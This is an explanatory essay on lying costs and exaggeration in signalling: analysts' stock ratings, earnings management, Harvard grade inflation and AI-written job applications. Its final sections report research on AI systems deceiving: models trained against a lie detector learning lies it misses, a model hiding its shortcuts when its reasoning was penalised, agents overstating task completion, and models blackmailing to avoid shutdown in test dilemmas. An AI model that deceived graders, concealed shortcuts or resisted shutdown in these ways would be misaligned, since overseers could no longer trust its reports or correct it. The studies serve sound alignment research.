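Recommendations from underwriters' analysts did 18 percentage points worse over the year than other analysts', even though underwriters investigate a company before they sell its shares and so should know more about it. The gap was still about 15 points after Michaely and Womack allowed for company size, industry and timing. Lack of skill does not explain it either, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, "buy" recommendations did better on companies that other banks had taken public than on the firm's own clients.

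Investors reacted less to the underwriters' recommendations, but the difference in the first three days was only 1.7 points of the 18 that had built up after a year. If all investors had known about the bias and corrected for it, the rest of the gap should not have been predictable. This favours a model with credulous receivers over one in which only lying costs limit exaggeration. The result is not very precise, though. The three-day difference could easily be chance, and the test of the one-year difference treats the stocks' returns as independent, although the companies all went public in the same two-year period.

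Later work challenged the conclusion about investors. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, examined conflicts of interest involving potential as well as current clients, and banking services other than underwriting. They found that analysts' ratings rose with the size of the conflict, but prices and trading volumes reflected a suitable discount, and returns over the following year did not depend on the conflict. The market as a whole may therefore correct for bias even if some investors do not.

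### Small traders take ratings literally

In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004; journal version 2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared small and large trades in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange to see which investors correct for bias. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions. For each group, they measured whether buyers or sellers were unusually eager to trade just after a new rating. Their main sample runs from February 1994 to July 2001, before the scandals over biased research changed the market.

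Of 121,130 analyst recommendations between late 1993 and 2002, fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings from analysts with no underwriting connection to the company averaged 3.76, and those from affiliated analysts averaged about a quarter of a point higher. The next table shows how traders responded to unaffiliated analysts.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
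|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders treated "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", which is roughly what strategic receivers should do when they expect exaggeration. They discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders made no such adjustment. A portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' ratings literally fell 17.8% short of its expected return over a year, compared with 4.5% for one that followed unaffiliated analysts' ratings.

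Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that would not explain why they failed to correct for the exaggeration common to almost all analysts. They could also have given more weight to ratings from the 105 of 382 brokerage firms that never underwrote shares in the data. These firms gave the least inflated ratings, yet small traders reacted less to their "buy" and "strong buy" ratings than to those of other firms.

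Malmendier and Shanthikumar found no sign that large traders had acted on the news in advance, which could also have explained their weaker reaction. Trading in both groups peaked on the day of the recommendation. However, trade size identifies investors imperfectly, since an institution can split a large order into small ones.

Small traders became less credulous from May 2002, after widely reported lawsuits over biased research. They began to sell after "hold" ratings and to respond more to "buy" ratings from firms that never underwrote securities.

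### Deliberate exaggeration or sincere optimism?

An analyst who recommends a client's stock too warmly may sincerely believe the recommendation. A bank may win the underwriting business because it values the company more highly than its competitors do, and its analysts may then grow attached to the company. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether sincere optimism or a conflict of interest better explained their results. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. These answers are insiders' opinions and don't show what the analysts were thinking.

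Analysts also publish earnings forecasts, which allow a better test of whether their high ratings reflect sincere optimism, since a sincere optimist should be optimistic in both. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007) found that affiliated analysts gave higher ratings than unaffiliated ones but lower forecasts of annual earnings. Affiliated analysts with the most optimistic ratings tended to make the most pessimistic forecasts, while unaffiliated analysts with more optimistic ratings tended to make more optimistic forecasts. Sincere optimism may therefore explain much of the inflation in unaffiliated analysts' ratings, but it does not explain the pattern among affiliated analysts.

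The low forecasts were not necessarily honest. Managers like to announce profits that beat expectations, so an analyst can please them with a high rating and a low forecast.

Evidence from other cases also points to deliberate exaggeration. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) examines 50 cases from the regulators' settlement with the investment banks in which analysts' public statements differed from their private beliefs. Institutions reduced their holdings while the misleading statements circulated. Regulators selected these cases because of the misconduct, so the sample does not show how common it was. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022) studies a similar pattern in China, where analysts recommended stocks to the public while fund managers connected to them were selling.

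Under the b/α rule, more credulous audiences hear less exaggeration. The difference between ratings and forecasts fits this rule poorly. Small traders followed the ratings and large traders followed the forecasts, yet affiliated analysts inflated the ratings.

Different lying costs could explain this. A forecast error is revealed soon, when the company reports its earnings, but a "buy" rating has no date by which it must prove right. With both believers and a lying cost, exaggeration is b/(α + k). For example, ratings with α = 0.5 and k = 0 are exaggerated by 2b, while forecasts with α = 0.1 and k = 0.9 are exaggerated by b. Analysts may also want investors to buy as much as possible, in which case believers don't limit exaggeration.

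### What changed after the settlement

The settlement and related rules limited bankers' influence over analysts. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations then became rarer and more informative. A review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that studies generally linked the reforms to better recommendations. The theory predicts this if the rules reduced the bias, b. But the stock market boom had recently ended and the scandals had made investors warier, which may explain some of the improvement.

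Kadan and colleagues also found that many brokerage firms replaced their five ratings with three. Analysts then used an additional label, "top pick", much more often for their favourite "buy" stocks. *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that a portfolio of top picks beat its benchmark by 17.6% a year. Using this label resembles Kartik's equilibria with several pools, in which senders who all make the highest claim distinguish themselves by how they phrase it. The resemblance is loose, because a top pick can also harm the analyst's career. According to Institutional Investor's report on an earlier version of the study, which covered 3,563 top picks, analysts whose picks did badly were more likely to move to lower-ranked firms, and prices reacted less to their later recommendations.

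These penalties are some of the best field evidence of a cost of misreporting, but they fall on analysts who turn out to be wrong, whether or not they lied. Institutions could also distinguish good top picks from bad ones, while individual investors could not.

Negative ratings are still rare. Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, counted 12,840 ratings in June 2026, of which 59.4% were "buy", 35.7% "hold" and 4.9% "sell". The "sell" share is close to that in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, although their figures cover different companies and count new recommendations instead of all current ratings. These shares alone do not prove that ratings are inflated, since analysts often choose which companies to cover and may drop those they dislike.

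### Earnings that the market expects managers to inflate

A manager who wants a higher share price can bring profits forward, for example by offering customers discounts to buy in December instead of January. In Jeremy Stein's model of this practice, in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), investors know that managers inflate profits this way and correct for it. Managers still do it because investors would undervalue a company that reported its profits without the usual boost.

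Suppose that bringing forward x million dollars of profit wastes x²/20 million, and that the manager values raising investors' estimate of current profit by a million as much as half a million of later profit. The manager then brings forward 5 million, which wastes 1.25 million. Investors subtract the 5 million, so the company gives up real profit without misleading anyone. This cost comes from running the business worse, and it would exist even if nobody punished false reports.

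Reported profits have no obvious ceiling, so the theory does not predict crowding at a highest claim. Researchers instead observe crowding just above zero. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found fewer small losses and more small profits than expected among American companies. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would otherwise have reported a small loss managed their earnings to show a profit. Durtschi and Easton (2005) object that the way researchers scale earnings and select companies can also produce this pattern.

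*A Rational Expectations Theory of Kinks in Financial Reporting* (Guttman, Kadan and Kandel, 2006) shows that reports can cluster in the middle of the scale even when investors are rational and attach no special importance to any number. In the paper's equilibrium, companies with middling profits form a pool that reports the same figure, while investors can infer the true profits of better and worse companies from their reports. With a quadratic lying cost, the average profit in the pool must be above the pool's midpoint, so the pool must form where higher profits are more common than lower ones. This is plausible near zero because most established companies make a profit.

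The data fit this model only partly. The model implies missing reports on both sides of the pool, whereas the familiar pattern is a shortage just below zero. Kartik's refinement would also rule out any pool below the highest possible claim, including this one. A simpler explanation is that lenders, boards and investors treat a loss differently from a profit, which gives managers a reason to avoid reporting a loss.

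### More A grades at Harvard

In October 2025, Harvard College reported that more than 60% of its undergraduate grades were As, compared with about a quarter two decades earlier. Teachers may grade generously to help students get better jobs, a motive Kartik and colleagues mention, or to avoid complaints and poor course evaluations. An A is the highest grade, so a teacher who gives one to good work can't give excellent work a higher one.

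The increase could reflect better work rather than more exaggeration by teachers, because Harvard has become more selective. Examiners could test this by marking old and new exam scripts together without knowing when students wrote them. The rise would reflect easier grading if the new scripts were no better. If they were better, more students might deserve an A, but the grade would still not distinguish among them.

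Crowding makes grades less informative in either case. If quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and every lower grade reveals quality exactly, a pool of width w adds w³/12 to the reader's average loss. Widening the pool from the top 25% to the top 60% increases this loss about fourteenfold.

The lying-cost model explains the crowding of grades better than their rise over time. For grades to keep rising, teachers' bias must grow, the cost of generous grading must fall, or the meaning of an A must change. The cost may fall because colleagues stop disapproving of high grades once they give them too. If everyone comes to agree that an A means "good work", a teacher who gives one for good work is no longer exaggerating.

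In February 2026, a Harvard committee proposed limiting As to 20% of the students in a course plus four more. A class of 100 could have 24 As, and a seminar of ten could have six. A limit like this prevents too many students from getting the top grade in large classes, but it doesn't make teachers more honest. Many students could get an A− instead, and getting an A would depend partly on how good the other students were.

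### Job applications after AI

A cover letter can impress an employer because it took work to write or because its claims would be risky to fake. Generative AI has greatly reduced the work of writing one, but not necessarily the risk of making false claims in it.

Suppose that a tailored letter takes a capable applicant one hour and a weak applicant three, and that each would spend up to two hours for a better chance of a job. Only the capable applicant writes one, so the employer can tell who is capable. If AI cuts the time to five minutes for both, both write letters, and the letters no longer help the employer tell them apart. But the employer can still believe a claim to hold a licence if the expected penalty for lying is as bad for the weak applicant as losing four hours.

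*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for individual projects. It uses a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before AI writing tools arrived, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not.

They also estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

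The study is good evidence that a signal loses its value when it becomes easy to produce. It does not directly test lying costs, because how tailored a letter is doesn't determine whether it is true. AI may also lower lying costs if it makes false work histories or fake portfolios easier to produce, but measuring that would require checking applicants' claims against the facts.

### Why average inflation does not identify the cause

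Suppose that quality is uniform from 0 to 1, the bias is 1/4 and 60% of a group receive the highest mark. A lying cost of about k = 0.41 produces this result when every reader is strategic, and so does having no lying cost when half of the readers are credulous. The same share can also occur without any exaggeration if 60% of the work deserves the highest mark under the agreed standard.

Data on how readers respond help to distinguish lying costs from credulity. With lying costs alone, readers treat the highest mark as worth 0.70, the true average of the group that receives it, whereas with credulity, half of them treat it as worth 1. The trading data are therefore more informative than the high share of "buy" ratings. They are evidence that some investors take the ratings at face value, but they do not rule out lying costs, because analysts who write for credulous investors may also fear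 for their reputations.

The average size of the exaggeration doesn't reveal α and k separately either. If the bias b is 0.1 and the exaggeration is 0.2, the formula b/(α + k) implies only that α and k add up to 0.5. If the bias is 0.05, they add up to 0.25. A researcher therefore needs an independent measure of the bias, and then a change in either the penalty or the audience while the other stays the same.

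The research scandals made investors more sceptical, which should have increased exaggeration according to the b/α rule. They also led regulators, at about the same time, to increase the penalties and reduce the bias, which should have decreased exaggeration. Optimistic ratings became rarer, but this does not show how much each change contributed. A cleaner study would randomly audit some senders and, separately, warn some readers about exaggeration and tell the senders that those readers had been warned.

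## Honesty penalties in AI training as partial lying costs

A company that trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, has more control than a researcher who studies analysts or teachers. It sets the penalty for false reports, chooses who reads the model's reports, and can check many of them against a record of what the model did. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a grader (a person or another model) gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

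The grader often sees only the answer, and if overstated answers impress it, training makes overstatement more likely. Deducting reward for the falsehoods the grader catches makes falsehoods of that kind less likely. These two pressures resemble, respectively, the bias and the lying cost in the reporting game. The comparison requires only that training moves the model towards answers that earn more reward, not that the model has desires or a conscience.

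### How far the premises carry over

| Reporting game | AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The sender wants a somewhat higher action than the truth warrants | Reward rises with the grader's opinion of the answer | No opinion is too high |
| The lying cost grows with the lie | The grader deducts reward for falsehoods it detects | The deduction may be the same for small and large lies |
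| Strategic receivers discount claims correctly | Graders and users read the answer | Graders may follow fixed rules, and users may believe what they read |
| Claims have a maximum | A model reports that it has fully completed a task | Some reports allow only "done" or "not done" |

Credulous readers limit exaggeration when an analyst worries that clients will buy too much. Here no opinion is too high, so only the deduction limits exaggeration.

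Suppose a coding agent, a model that carries out software tasks on its own, reports what share of a task it has completed. The true share t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent claims m, its reward is the grader's estimate of t minus k(m − t)². In equilibrium, there is a cutoff value of t below which the agent's exaggeration approaches 1/(2k) and above which it claims full completion. The table compares a grader who discounts claims correctly with one who believes them.

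| Lying cost k | Cutoff, discounting grader | True average behind "fully completed" | Cutoff, believing grader | True average behind "fully completed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At k = 2 with a discounting grader, "fully completed" can mean that anywhere from 60% to 100% of the work is done, whereas a claim of 0.70 would reveal the true share exactly. A higher penalty narrows the range of work reported as fully completed but does not eliminate it, so the most favourable report is still the least informative.

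This prediction depends on a penalty that grows with the lie. Suppose instead that the grader believes all claims and that any false claim carries an average penalty of 0.3, whatever its size. An agent that has completed less than 70% of the task then gains by claiming to have finished, while one that has completed more does better by telling the truth. Agents that falsely report "fully completed" have done only 35% of the task on average. Developers could distinguish the two cases by checking how much work was done when agents falsely claimed to have finished. These claims should come from nearly finished tasks under the quadratic penalty and from the least finished tasks under the fixed one.

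The grader may also be wrong. If its answer key contains mistakes, a heavier penalty makes the AI model reproduce them, much as a lying penalty in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model makes senders pass on errors in the official language.

### Training to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when reward depends on an audience and nobody penalizes falsehood. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

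The readers saw the messages but not the facts behind them. After training, a separate model compared new messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the percentage of messages in which the separate model found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments as well |
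|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Falsehoods became more common in every row except the last, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The figures in the paper's abstract sometimes combine results from different models or training methods, so these percentages are a safer guide.

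The rise fits the prediction that a bias without a lying cost leads to exaggeration, but the models exaggerated far less than the theory predicts. If readers believe everything and lying has no cost, every message should make the strongest possible claim, yet the checking model found no falsehoods in most messages. The training was short, and both models had already been trained as assistants, which may have given them some tendency towards accuracy.

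Falsehood also explains little of the models' success. When people compared sales pitches from the original Llama model and the version trained on comments, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing or emphasis that the checking model did not count as false.

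### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) added an honesty penalty to AI training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They counted an answer as deceptive if the background directly contradicted it. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the background shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

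Their detector was a simple statistical classifier, trained on 5% of the examples, that read the model's internal activity as the model processed an answer. The rest of the experiment simulated labellers who judge the answers. Cheap labellers prefer a lie they do not notice to the truth, while expensive ones recognize lies. An expensive labeller reviewed each answer the detector flagged. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

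If the detector caught each lie with the same probability p, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. Lying would have a higher average reward than honesty only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. But with GRPO, the main training method, the trained models lied in more than 85% of answers when the detection rate was below about 75%.

Some lies were more likely to be caught than others. Under GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The detector depended partly on wording, so training could find lies that the detector tended to miss. Such lies scored close to 2, even though the detector caught most of the lies in the original data. In the theory of lying costs, a claim's cost depends on its distance from the truth, but here it depended mainly on whether the detector recognized the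 lie.

The results also varied with the training method. The table gives the results for three trained models on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies caught when labelling the data | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers and does not try out new ones during training. At realistic detection rates, it kept deception below 25%. DPO had access to the same labelled data as GRPO, and undetected lies still earned the most reward, so the difference in deception comes from how thoroughly each method searched for such lies.

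A standard term in GRPO's objective, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, also restrained deception. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough restraint brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate near 90%, the restraint mattered much less, because successful lies were too rare for the reward system to learn from.

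These results support the objection that training need not reach an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the sender has already found its best reply, so how it searched should not matter. Here, models were often honest because training stopped before finding the most rewarding answers. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a reward system that tracked the intended rewards more closely, deception generally rose at any given detection rate. A more effective training method could therefore weaken a partial penalty's protection against deception.

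Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies this process directly. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests the framework on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could show whether a reporting model's exaggeration was still increasing when training stopped, which calculating the equilibrium cannot show.

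Cundy and Gleave tested models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found no clear trend with size. They expected larger models to make detectors more accurate but also to learn evasion from fewer successful examples. The models' lies contradicted stated facts and were graded only as caught or not caught. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about penalties with imperfect detection but little evidence about small exaggerations.

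### When the penalty falls on an admission

A penalty can also discourage honest reports by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that affected how openly a model discussed its shortcuts. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The grader could see the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, so a penalty meant for shortcuts also penalized the model for mentioning them.

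According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

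If those solution features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Mentioned shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80, but a developer who counted just those would have thought the penalty was working. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46.

This was the reverse of a lying cost, because the model lost reward for accurately describing what it had done. Written reasoning is not quite a report to a receiver, and the evidence comes from one small run. But the same problem would arise with an agent's final report if the agent lost more reward for admitting to unfinished work than for concealing it.

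### Lowering the bias or raising the cost

Training might raise k by making false claims less rewarding. It might also lower b by changing which outcomes the model tends to pursue. The claims of separating types depend only on b/k, so doubling k has the same effect on them as halving b.

The difference appears when the penalty is removed and only cheap talk is left. If b is 1/4, the receiver learns nothing. If training has lowered b to 1/8, she still learns whether the type is above or below 1/4, and her average loss is 0.036 instead of 0.083. This matters because a model in ordinary use usually receives no reward or penalty for its answers. Only the tendency that training produced remains, and that might be accuracy in general or only in situations like those the grader checked.

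*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing broader tendencies in Anthropic's Claude models. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations cut misbehaviour in three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

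Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on test-like scenarios, with 28 times less data. The model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of principles, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

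Training a model on situations close to a test could fix its test result without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitation dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The difference resembles that between a penalty that works only where auditors look and a change that also applies elsewhere.

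These experiments do not establish that training lowered b. They measured blackmail and sabotage, not exaggerated reports, and mostly trained the models on examples instead of penalizing them. A general reluctance to deceive, which is a lying cost in Kartik's model, would also carry over to new situations. To distinguish a lying cost from a lower b, a researcher would have to measure what an AI model does when it can get the same outcome without saying anything false, as Gneezy did with people.

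The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that reward creates the bias. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that their training had mostly not rewarded blackmail by accident. They think that their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, did not cover tasks in which the model acts through software tools, so on those tasks the model fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including fiction about AI. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. If some misreporting has a similar origin, raising the penalty in the situations a grader already covers would not address it.

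A developer can also change the reward itself by giving the agent one reward for its work and a separate one for the accuracy of its report. If the report cannot affect the reward for the work, a favourable report gains the agent nothing, so b is zero. The grader must then judge the work without relying on the report, but the report is often needed because that is hard to do.

### Language models as senders

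Researchers have also put language models directly into the Crawford–Sobel game. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of sender. The sender had a type between 0 and 1, which they call the state, and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned to estimate the state from a model's messages.

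With no bias, the models reported the state exactly. With a positive bias, they usually reported the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports came within 0.002 of this sum. The pooled results exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it often broke the format rules. On a measure where 1 means that messages fully reveal the state, the other models scored 0.96 at the smallest positive bias and 0.82 at the largest. The most informative cheap-talk equilibrium would score 0.53 and 0.18.

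Cai and Wang found that people also reveal more than cheap talk theory predicts, but the models did so far more consistently. Adding b is the best reply to a receiver who believes every number, and it is what a level-1 sender does in Crawford's account of limited reasoning. It gains nothing against a receiver who has learned to subtract b. The models behaved almost the same whether their instructions stressed honesty or told them to maximize their own payoff.

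When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four designed to reason at length stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Using intervals usually reduced the sender's payoff, because the receiver had already adapted to whatever the sender said. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models would be vague when vagueness raised their payoff.

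In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), two copies of Llama-3.3-70B acted as traders in a simulated firm and reported their positions to a manager who could not see those positions. The traders almost never lied when lying brought no payoff. The theory predicts this at b = 0 even without a lying cost, so the result is not evidence that the model had one. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), model agents managing a shared resource could announce their plans. Some made false announcements to influence their neighbours, and disclosure changed the form of the deception.

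None of these studies tests whether low types separate and high types pool when lying has a cost. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game could test this with one change, deducting k(m − t)² from the sender's payoff. With b = 0.12 and k = 0.5, senders in equilibrium exaggerate by up to 0.24 but still reveal their state when it is below about 0.71, and claim 1 in all higher states. A sender who expects to be believed would exaggerate by only 0.08 and would claim 1 only in states above 0.92. These predictions differ enough for a modest experiment to distinguish them. The experiment should include both models trained in the game and models that are only given its rules, since a model may respond differently to a described penalty than to training with one.

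### Language models as receivers

Developers increasingly use models to grade, monitor and work with other models, so the reader of a model's report may be another model. That reader's credulity then affects both the reward the reporting model receives in training and the harm its false reports cause once it is deployed.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measured how accusations changed the beliefs of 40 models in Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. The models had between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters. The study describes a pattern of uncritical credulity towards speakers the models already trusted. A single share α of credulous receivers would not capture this, because the same model can be credulous with one sender and sceptical with another. A sender could also build trust with accurate reports and exploit it later, which a game with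 a single report leaves out.

A model's stated doubts are not a reliable measure of its scepticism either. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave models 196 false notices, such as payment requests or announcements of schedule changes, and recorded how credible they rated each notice and what they then did with software tools. Models sometimes carried out harmful instructions from notices they had said they distrusted. Researchers who want to estimate α for AI systems therefore have to measure the models' actions.
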